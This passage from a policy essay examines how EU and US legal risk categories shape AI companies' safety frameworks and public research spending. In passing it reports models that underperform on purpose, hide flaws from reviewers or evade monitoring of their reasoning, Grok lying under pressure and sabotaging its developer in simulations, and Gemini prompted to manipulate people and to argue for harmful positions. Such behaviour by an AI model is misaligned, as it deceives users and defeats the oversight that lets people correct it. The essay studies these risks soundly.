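OpenAI's framework covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still in its early stages. The framework sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. According to the extract that METR reproduces, the Code calls for measurable tiers for every systemic risk that a signatory identifies. The published framework is a summary of the one OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, so the full version could contain a tier for manipulation. The Future of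 Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies on safety, recommends more generally in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing before it. An influence campaign needs accounts, an audience and coordination, and testing the model alone reproduces none of these. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with regularly reporting how it disrupts malicious uses of its systems. But monitoring can begin only after release, and it catches only what happens on services the company can see. If regulators accept OpenAI's argument, the Code's inclusion of manipulation would create work for investigators but little for experimental researchers.

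OpenAI relabelled a good deal of existing material under the other headings. The second CBRN tier describes a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The wording is identical to the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, and the third tier repeats the "Critical" threshold. AI self-improvement, a separate category in April 2025, is now part of loss of control, and it is the only part of that risk whose tiers OpenAI does not call exploratory. The company has moved mature work under the law's heading, as the laboratory in the earlier example did when it filed tests on A under B.

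Some changes go beyond relabelling. In April 2025 OpenAI classed sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and undermining safeguards as research topics that did not yet qualify for tracking. Its loss-of-control tiers now describe models that subtly underperform when instructed to, hide flaws from expert reviewers or evade monitoring of their written reasoning. Defining a tier is a small step towards testing for it. OpenAI went less far on nuclear and radiological weapons, which were also research topics in 2025. They fall within the law's CBRN category, but the tiers cover biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

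### Google DeepMind: a capability level for manipulation

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its voluntary framework without any separate legal document. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the change on 22 September, about two months after the Commission published the Code. The change introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, the company's term for a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result.

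Flynn and colleagues attribute the change to the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, although the timing also fits the view that the Code prompted it. Google DeepMind researchers published a classification of the mechanisms of manipulation in 2024, the year before OpenAI dropped persuasion, and the later experiments use it. This supports Flynn and colleagues' explanation and shows that, at least in this case, some of the research came before the final Code.

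The Code's influence is easier to see in the wording. Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models that interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, the same three verbs as in the Code. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google DeepMind promises an early review if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy. OpenAI uses both phrases to describe its duty to update reports under the AI Act, and the two competitors are unlikely to have arrived at them independently.

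In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the levels for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 replaces them with a level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. It also sets out how to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and requires periodic assessments, including of risky uses inside Google. Version 3.1 still treats manipulation, the other less mature risk, as exploratory. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the manipulation level, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

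The change to misalignment came less than four months before the Commission could enforce the duties underlying the Code, and a signatory would want acceptance criteria for loss of control by then. Models had also become more capable, which would have been reason enough for the change, and the documents are consistent with both explanations.

### The manipulation experiments

In March 2026 the company published the research behind its manipulation tests, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country. The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

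Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of roughly equal size. The first group talked to a model that was told to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative tactics. The second group's model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third group did not talk to a model and instead turned over information cards that favoured one side. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, and everyone gave their opinion again at the end.

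Suppose the model is instructed to argue for a policy. If a participant begins at 35, mildly against the policy, and ends at 60, the researchers count a reversed belief. If a participant begins at 60 and ends at 90, the researchers count a strengthened belief.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on their new opinions. In the policy studies, they asked participants to sign a petition and to donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaigning organisation. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a dietary supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

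| Subject | Effect on beliefs | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model strengthened and reversed more beliefs than the cards | More people would sign a petition; no significant difference in donations |
| Finance | Both versions did better than the cards; instructions to manipulate strengthened more beliefs | More people staked their bonus; no significant difference in requests for advice |
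| Health | Instructions to manipulate reversed more beliefs; without them, the model strengthened fewer than the cards did | No significant difference |

The comparison with the cards shows that Gemini 3 Pro can change people's minds, but not that manipulation is the reason, since a conversation may simply hold people's attention better than cards do. Comparing the model with and without instructions to manipulate is more informative, and the differences were mostly small. In the policy studies, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its responses with those instructions and in 8.8 per cent without them, yet the two versions had about the same success. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more frequent manipulation does not necessarily work better, and that evaluators should measure attempts and results separately.

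Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in beliefs, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons they made. They used another language model to count the tactics, after checking its judgements against 5,401 human annotations.

Results from one country or subject did not reliably predict results from others. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model was most successful in finance and least successful in health, although part of that gap may be because the cards were unusually persuasive in the health studies. A company that wanted a reliable answer would therefore have to repeat the experiment for many countries and subjects, which would be expensive.

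This research was probably not designed to satisfy the Code. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the studies, gives the motive as models getting better at conversation and does not mention regulation. Akbulut and colleagues discuss the AI Act and the Code by name, and observe that earlier work dealt mostly with persuasion or deception, while much public and regulatory interest is in harmful manipulation. But the legal definitions depend mainly on harmful outcomes, whereas Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails. They also leave out the use of a model to write propaganda for other people to spread, and they acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses manipulation of whole societies, which is the scale the Code is concerned with.

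The experiments did help the company comply with its own policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four risk domains, and the studies provided the method for testing it. Most plausibly, then, an existing research programme gained a formal role in release decisions shortly after the Code made it compulsory to assess manipulation. Only the company's budget could show whether the programme would have recruited 10,101 people without the Code.

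### Anthropic: a legal list and a preferred list

There is less evidence that Anthropic tracked manipulation. Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, according to CADE's news item *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But when it presented its Frontier Compliance Framework that December in response to SB 53, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and left out manipulation, which SB 53 does not require companies to cover.

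A later description repeats the sentence almost word for word but adds "harmful manipulation" to the end of the list. It appears on the Transparency Hub, a web page that Anthropic last updated on 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Anthropic may have added the phrase in an earlier update, and it may have been correcting an incomplete description without changing the framework. Either way, the risk is listed in the description of the legal document but not in the voluntary policy's thresholds.

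The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. In December 2025, METR had described the policy as covering cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026, cyber offence and nuclear and radiological threats were on Anthropic's legal list but had no threshold in its voluntary policy.

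This is a partial version of the test in which a category disappears, except that the company removed the category and the law kept it. Research on cyberattacks has continued. Anthropic still lists cybersecurity among the risks it studies and has given more than 40 additional organisations access to a model so they can find vulnerabilities in their software. The law may be helping to sustain this work, but customers who want secure software are also sustaining it. Nuclear and radiological risks would be a better test because they have no comparable market, but a framework does not show how much work Anthropic does on them.

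In June 2026, Anthropic proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that legislators adopt a list of four risks that developers should test for: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it chose them because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and because AI could plausibly enable it in the near term.

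| Code of Practice | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Biological weapons only |
| Cyber offence | Offensive cyber operations |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Not included |
| Not named separately | Automated research and development |

The proposal closely resembles the voluntary lists in METR's comparison, which often included automated research but rarely persuasion. It suggests that Anthropic has manipulation on its legal list because of the EU rather than by its own choice. However, a proposal confined to catastrophes doesn't imply that lesser harms are unimportant, and Anthropic says it still studies discrimination and election integrity.

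Companies also influence the law. Anthropic recommends that Congress adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP like the EU's, and a threshold of either $500 million in revenue, like California's, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. If Congress enacted this proposal, the law would closely match the company's research, and anyone who read only the statute might conclude that the law had shaped the research.

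The proposal would require every covered developer to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of enactment to assess the four risks. This would guarantee a market for firms that test for biological capabilities or automated research, but a firm that runs experiments on manipulation would find legally required work only in Europe.

### One framework or two

OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept their voluntary framework and written a separate compliance framework, while Google DeepMind has continued to revise a single document. Whether a lab keeps the two separate affects how much legal risk categories can influence its research.

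OpenAI says it keeps the two documents separate because its own framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. That framework can therefore define catastrophe differently from the law and cover models below a legal compute threshold. Anthropic similarly wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the rules. Companies also have a legal reason to separate the documents, since breaking an ambitious promise in the framework that SB 53 requires could lead to a penalty. With two documents, a company can put firm duties in one and experimental ideas in the other. It can also revise its own list of risks quickly when researchers learn something new.

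The drawback of separate frameworks is that if a company's researchers plan their work around the voluntary one, a risk that appears only in the compliance framework could be left to lawyers and compliance staff. That would be a mild form of the symbolic compliance that Edelman described. A single framework makes this less likely, because a newly listed risk goes through the same process as the others. At Google DeepMind, for example, a model that comes close to the manipulation level triggers an assessment and a response plan, just as it would for cyberattacks.

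Separate documents also weaken one argument for legislation. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". But the duty to follow a framework covers only the one a company publishes to comply with the law, and Anthropic describes its older policy as voluntary. Anthropic can therefore drop commitments that appear only in the older policy as easily as before.

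A single framework can have the opposite problem. If every promise in it might carry legal weight, a cautious lawyer has reason to delete or qualify the bold ones, and readers can't tell what the company would have liked to do. Still, Google DeepMind's single framework covers manipulation more substantially than OpenAI's compliance framework does. But Google DeepMind had researchers studying manipulation before either document existed, so the difference may have little to do with the number of documents.

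### Tests under the new headings

System cards, the reports that companies publish when they release a model, give more direct evidence of testing. Anthropic states that its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* covers tests relating to both its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework, a legal document, is now part of the company's stated reason for testing. The tests aren't necessarily new, because one biology test can serve both documents.

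xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, has sections on both harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR's comparison four months earlier had not listed manipulation among the risks in xAI's policy. The phrase "harmful manipulation" comes from the Code, but xAI refers to its own framework and does not mention the Code, so the tests may have had another purpose.

xAI ran only one test for manipulation, a game called MakeMeSay. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against an older and smaller xAI model, compared with 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI calls the benchmark "particularly simple" and concludes from the low win rate that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk of advanced persuasion.

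OpenAI devised the game and reported results from it in 2024, before it moved persuasion out of its framework. The game is now another company's only evidence on manipulation. It is played between two models, and Akbulut and colleagues see a weakness in all such benchmarks because manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind. A company could fill in the same part of a form with either a few of these games or nine studies with more than 10,000 people.

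The loss-of-control section is broader and relies largely on existing benchmarks. Grok 4.20 lied in 27 per cent of cases on a test of honesty under pressure, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4. In simulated situations designed to provoke sabotage, it acted against xAI's interests 4 per cent of the time, down from 12 per cent. Both results are somewhat relevant to whether people could keep control of a more capable model. The section also reports whether Grok gives up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. xAI itself gives these problems, sycophancy and overconfidence, as examples of harm that is not catastrophic, and neither is close to what the Code means by loss of control.

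A company's attention to a risk in its framework also doesn't guarantee that its models behave well. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how often models agreed to argue for harmful positions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users on unambiguously harmful topics, an improvement on earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, including on mass murder. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies with a capability level for manipulation, and it had tested Gemini 3 Pro against it. That test measures whether a model can change minds, while FAR.AI's measures whether it will refuse to try. King notes that Google DeepMind tests its safeguards on dangerous topics separately. A legal duty to assess manipulation could lead a company to do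 more research on its models' ability to persuade but no more on their refusals, which may matter more to someone using the model today.

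## Public money: contracts, grants and changes of official remit

AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety research, but governments publish much of what they buy. A contract notice normally gives the price, the task and the legal power behind the purchase. It can therefore provide more direct evidence than a company's safety framework of whether funding follows legal categories.

Parliaments write legal risk categories into statutes. Ministers and agencies decide a public body's official remit, which is the set of risks it works on, and they can sometimes change it with a press release. The EU makes both kinds of decision. Britain has no AI statute and the United States has no federal one like the AI Act, so their AI institutes have worked from official remits. If all three governments buy similar research, legislation was probably not necessary to produce it.

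### The AI Office's tender

The EU's AI Office has to supervise companies that know far more about their models than it does. In 2025 it sought outside help through a €9.08 million tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The tender relies on three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model.

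The Commission divided the work into six lots. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives a budget for each, and these add up to the official total. SamuelK works for a firm that advises bidders.

| Lot | Budget | Share | Must signatories of the Code always assess it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | €1.8 million | 20% | Yes |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | 22% | Yes |
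| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% | Yes |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% | Yes |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 13% | No |
| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% | Not a risk |

Three quarters of the money goes to the four specified systemic risks. The Commission chose the lots, and neither the Act nor the finished Code of Practice required this division. Article 92 of the Act refers to systemic risks in general, and the tender came before the finished Code. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) dates the tender to 2 May, about two months before the Code came out. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported the tender in the same issue as the Code's missed deadline. Drafts of the Code already existed, so the tender and the Code probably drew on the same list.

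The European AI Office had started with a longer list of risks. For a workshop in December 2024, it sought contributions on major accidents, discrimination and privacy as well as CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, according to BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*. By May, major accidents no longer had their own heading, and discrimination had become part of the sociotechnical lot. Officials made that change without any amendment to the law, and it affected which specialists had work to bid for.

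The sociotechnical lot is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that law redirects research. SamuelK describes the lot as covering bias, discrimination, and threats to free speech or health that emerge at scale. The Office set aside as much money for these risks as for manipulation, although only manipulation is on the Code's compulsory list for companies. It could do so because the Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights.

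#### What the contractors must deliver

The five risk lots have similar tasks. Contractors first hold workshops with the Office to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds. A scenario might involve a person with some biology training asking an AI model for help with a dangerous project. The threshold would specify how much the AI model could improve that person's chances of success before the Office considered the risk serious.

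The contractors then fit existing public tests into the risk model and build new ones that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy makes these tests more reliable, because a company that had seen the questions could train its model on them. But it also prevents academics from checking or building on the tests, so part of this research will add little to public knowledge.

Contractors also write a standard procedure for assessing the risk and a template for reporting the results. The procedure and template may have more influence than the tests themselves, because companies that want to know how the regulator will judge them have a reason to adopt the template. Bowker and Star also found that people stop noticing classifications once they work with them every day. Contractors brief the Office on new models and incidents, and carry out larger studies on request, including red-teaming and human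 uplift studies.

FAR.AI, the group that tested whether models would argue for harmful positions, leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) names two partners: SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors provide threat models, CBRN expertise and engineering for the evaluations. Over three years, the consortium must give the Office threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios it identifies, and assessments of leading models. FAR.AI will also red-team models as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

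SecureBio (2026) describes its own part of the work in more detail:

- It will adapt tests that already exist, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's framework.
- It will write new tests for biological scenarios that current ones do not cover.
- It will measure how well human experts do on the tests, so that the Office can compare a model's score with theirs.
- It will build the software for running the tests in the same way on every model.

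The first task is close to relabelling existing work, since SecureBio had created the virology test before the contract. The second is new research that follows from a gap in the regulator's list of scenarios. The human comparison falls between the two. It may be the most scientifically useful of the four tasks, because a score of 40 per cent on a difficult test means little without a virologist's score for comparison.

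In biological risk, the AI Act added a government buyer to an existing market for evaluations. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although no federal statute requires American companies to run such tests.

The sociotechnical contract went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, whose collaborators include the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work began in January 2026 and continues until the end of 2028. Technopolis and its collaborators will develop a way of modelling sociotechnical risks, tools to identify them and a "technical compliance toolkit". They will also produce regular monitoring reports and carry out evaluations when the Office requests them.

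Technopolis had previously supported the AI Office in preparing the Code, so the firm has helped write the rules and will now help decide how to measure compliance with them. Its role resembles that of Edelman's legal intermediaries. SamuelK had complained that EU tenders on AI routinely go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork better than the subject. The CBRN award doesn't fit that complaint. The sociotechnical award fits it only partly, because the consultancy brought in specialists.

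### Money tied to the high-risk list

Spending connected with the high-risk list has produced more compliance tools than research. It began before the AI Act was adopted, when the Commission invited proposals on 15 February 2024 for three projects to prepare for the Act. The call document, the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), uses the Act's categories to specify whom the projects should serve.

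The first project, an "innovation accelerator", was to help small companies and public bodies that develop high-risk systems or general-purpose models. Its products would include some clear research, in the form of "metrics and benchmarks" for checking a system against the Act's requirements. They would also include software for identifying a system's risk level and tools for self-assessment, which are less clearly research.

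The second project was to support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The Act requires member states to set them up. The Commission wanted all 27 states to take part and at least 60 providers to join during the testing phase. It suggested measuring success by lower compliance costs and faster access to the market, and did not propose counting risks discovered or reduced.

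The third project has the most direct basis in the statute. The European Commission's *Article 84* reproduces the Commission's duty to "designate one or more Union AI testing support structures". These facilities are to develop new ways of analysing AI systems and to test products for the authorities. For example, an inspector who suspected a CV-ranking program of discrimination could ask a facility to test it. Such tests would partly make up for the lack of compulsory outside testing of hiring software.

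To prepare for these facilities, the Commission paid for a pilot. The European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) required the winner to try out test methods on real systems, train inspectors, and help standards bodies work out how to check systems against the Act's "requirements for High-Risk scenarios". This is an unusually direct path from a legal category to public research money, but the budget was €1.5 million, less than the AI Office later allotted to CBRN risks alone. The high-risk duties have also been postponed, so the inspectors will have to wait to inspect systems under them.

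Digital Watch's *The EU invests €67.5 million in AI projects* reports on the funding round that included the three projects. The pilot accounts for about 2 per cent of that round, which also covered cloud computing and digital public services, so the €67.5 million total is a poor guide to spending on safety.

The EU and its member states are spending an even larger sum, more than €220 million, on testing and experimentation facilities, with €40–60 million for each project, according to the European Commission. This figure could mislead in the same way, because the facilities mainly exist to bring AI to market in particular industries. Companies use them to try out AI in realistic settings such as farms, hospitals, factories and cities. Neither farming nor manufacturing is among the eight areas of the Act's high-risk list. The European Office of Cyprus (EOC) says the facilities started on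 1 January 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and that they can also support the Act's sandboxes.

### Grants for academic research

Academics propose their own projects, unlike contractors, who do what the AI Office asks, but a funder can still steer them through the text of a call. In 2025, Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, offered €7 million for ways to assess general-purpose AI. The call's expected results, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, include support for the AI Office in evaluating models, and methods to "facilitate self-evaluation for GPAI model developers to ensure compliance with AI Act requirements".

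Applicants could choose from three areas: forecasting new capabilities, assessing capabilities that are economically important or open to misuse, and explaining how capabilities arise inside a model. The call gives CBRN hazards and cybersecurity threats as examples of misuse. It doesn't name manipulation or loss of control, although a proposal on either could probably have fitted under forecasting or explanation. The official description, CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, also includes a request for methods to assess fairness and "alignment with human values". Researchers with quite different interests could therefore apply without changing their subject much.

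Researchers submitted 28 proposals, and the Commission selected two. Twenty passed the quality threshold, and those 20 asked for €75 million in total. Thirteen proposals scored at least 13 out of 15, so at least eleven strong ones missed selection. The laboratory in the earlier example could expand only if it found qualified people, but in this case Europe appears to have had more willing and reasonably qualified teams than money. A larger budget could have expanded research on assessing AI without obvious cuts elsewhere, though some applicants would presumably have left other projects to do the work.

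KnoWare, a project from the same round, combines scientific and legal aims. According to CORDIS, its researchers want to detect early forms of a capability before the full capability appears. They will use methods from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, to show gradual improvement where an ordinary benchmark shows a sudden jump. For example, if a test gives credit only for completing all ten steps of a task, a model that improves from three correct steps to nine still scores zero, then seems to gain the ability suddenly when it reaches ten. Counting the correct steps would warn researchers earlier that the model was improving.

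Researchers would be interested in that problem even without regulation, but the project summary lists "guidance for systemic risk management under the AI Act" among the expected results. According to SINTEF, a large European research institute, the project runs from 2026 to 2029 and has 13 partners. The guidance could be useful to regulators, but the wording alone doesn't show whether the Act changed the experiments or only the funding application.

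In other cases, the legal term created the research question. The Act's test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and somebody has to turn that phrase into a measurement. In October 2025 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published a set of outside studies to inform this work, the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. One study uses models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the researchers reduce the scores to a few numbers with a statistical method called principal components analysis. A regulator could then see how close a new model comes to the leading ones. Other researchers had already studied how to compare capabilities, but the Act created the need for a legal dividing line.

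Calls of this kind are uncommon. The assessment topic was one of seven in a round worth €132 million and received about 5 per cent of the money. The other six dealt with subjects such as sensors, soft robotics and software engineering. The next year's round included AI agents for practical applications and robots for industry, according to HaDEA's *Achieving open strategic autonomy in digital and emerging enabling technologies* (2026). EU officials often require AI projects to comply with the Act but much less often pay researchers to investigate the risks it names.

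Funders in Britain and the United States supported related research without a comparable statute. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon together offered up to $20 million for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the NSF started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme on the safety of machine learning, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, also in 2023. The fairness programme began two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so academic work on bias had substantial public support before any law listed hiring or credit scoring as high-risk.

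### Britain: a new name for the institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 without passing a law, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted the institute's work "won't change", but that his department said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

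When the institute was founded, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that it would work on all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The government's decision to cut bias from the institute's scope therefore concerned Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. He doubted that the government had a plan to deal with bias elsewhere.

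Kyle answered ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He argued that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the staff's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. His department handled bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had offered up to £400,000 for that competition in 2023, less than the price of several of the institute's individual contracts.

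These contracts are a way to check Kyle's claim. The table draws on Contracts Finder, a government database, and on notices from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute.

| Date | Subject | Value | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Safeguards and offensive cyber capabilities | £128,770 | Contracts Finder |
| February 2024 | Cyber evaluation and safeguards | £293,151 | Contracts Finder |
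| June 2024 | Measuring offensive cyber capabilities | £440,000 | Contracts Finder |
| August 2024 (invitation to bid) | Chemical and biological evaluations | £950,000 | DSIT |
| September 2024 | Accessible cyberattacks | £459,000 | Contracts Finder |
| November 2024 | Threats to models' safeguards | £298,000–£600,000 | Contracts Finder |
| December 2024 | Cyberattack exercises | £545,000 | Contracts Finder |
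| March 2025 (bids closed in December 2024) | Simulated company networks for cyber tests | £999,600 | Contracts Finder |
| July 2025 | Cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5,000,000 | DSIT |

The first eight entries are worth between £4.1 million and £4.4 million, and all come from before the renaming or from tenders that had already closed by then. Six concern cyberattacks and none concerns bias. This supports Kyle, because the institute was already buying security research, whatever Sunak had promised.

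The contract of July 2025 is larger than the other eight together. DSIT first estimated its value at £2.5 million and then doubled it. It received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and chose Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. The change of remit may not explain the expansion, because cyber testing had already been growing for a year. Despite the institute's change of name, DSIT also still described its mission much as it had in 2023, as reducing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI.

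The renaming is therefore a weak natural experiment. Removing a category can reduce spending only if there was some before, and these contracts show none on bias. The contracts also leave out most of what the institute does, because it employs many researchers of its own and awards grants.

The grants fit Kyle's account less well. Before it was renamed, the AI Security Institute opened its Systemic AI Safety Grants, an £8.5 million programme run with UKRI, to study what could go wrong when people use AI throughout education, health care and finance. The suggested topics included AI-generated misinformation and changes in the labour market, as well as the protection of critical infrastructure. Although the call did not name bias as a topic, the institute evidently did have a social agenda, since much of the programme went well beyond the "serious AI risks with security implications" in Kyle's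 statement.

In July 2025, under its new name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for research on making advanced AI behave as people intend. The difference between the two programmes is consistent with a narrower remit, but also with growing concern about AI models, which had become much better at acting on their own.

An addition to the remit is easier to trace than the removal. When Kyle announced the new name, he also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute set up the team to study subjects a minister had named. Neither fraud nor child sexual abuse is one of the Code's four specified risks, and no AI statute required the institute to study them.

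### The American consortium

The US government changed its priorities in stages. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations, to develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, which removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. The earlier agreement had encouraged members to address discrimination by AI models based on gender, race, age or wealth.

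Under a new president, NIST decided to stop asking for work on fairness, although Congress had not changed the law. When NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026, it cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan. The 2020 Act had also been in force when NIST was asking for work on fairness. A statute this broad leaves the choice of risks almost entirely to whoever runs the agency.

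The renamed NIST AI Consortium has six task groups. Most of them cover general methods, such as draft standards for testing and templates for documenting data and models. NIST also restarted the earlier consortium's group on chemical and biological security. The remaining group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. It does not study discrimination in hiring or lending, so anyone who counted projects by searching for "bias" would wrongly conclude that such work had continued.

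It is difficult to say how much research these changes stopped, because the whole consortium appears to have slowed down. In NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, officials said they expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. Even work on biological security, a risk the administration still cared about, needed a restart. A comparison between fairness and biological work would therefore show both declining, for reasons that may have had little to do with the revised agreement.

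Funding is of little help here either, because members sign cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment but does not pay its partners. A university team that left the consortium would lose contacts and influence over standards but keep its grants. Outsiders may also learn less from now on, because members can describe their role publicly only in a paragraph that NIST has written, and must submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publication.

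NSF had more direct leverage over academics. In April 2025 it announced it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. The policy did not single out AI, but research on algorithmic discrimination or AI-written propaganda can fall under those descriptions. Withdrawing a grant stops the salaries it funds, so work on the subject is likely to shrink, as the theory predicts when a category disappears. Here, though, the category came from the agency's own priorities, and a federal court later ordered NSF to restore grants to researchers at the University of California.

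### How much the money could move

The AI Office's tender, the Horizon topic and the testing pilot total about €17.6 million, most of it spread over three years or more. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) opened a single request for technical safety proposals on which it expected to spend about $40 million, roughly twice as much, and it planned to commit the money within five months. Philanthropists can therefore influence academic AI safety research at least as strongly as the EU's legal categories now do through public spending.

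AI companies don't publish comparable totals for safety research, but their size gives some idea of how far their spending could exceed public funding. A company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend $5 million a year on safety if it devoted 1 per cent of its revenue to that work. The AI Office tender, at about €3 million a year for all six lots, would not pay for training even one model at the EU's compute threshold.

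Public purchases are too small to change a large company's priorities by themselves, but they matter more to specialists outside the companies. The €1.8 million for CBRN amounts to €600,000 a year. Split equally, that would give each of the consortium's six organisations about €100,000 a year, perhaps enough for one experienced researcher. A contract that guarantees a salary for three years can determine whether a small organisation hires a virologist or another policy analyst.

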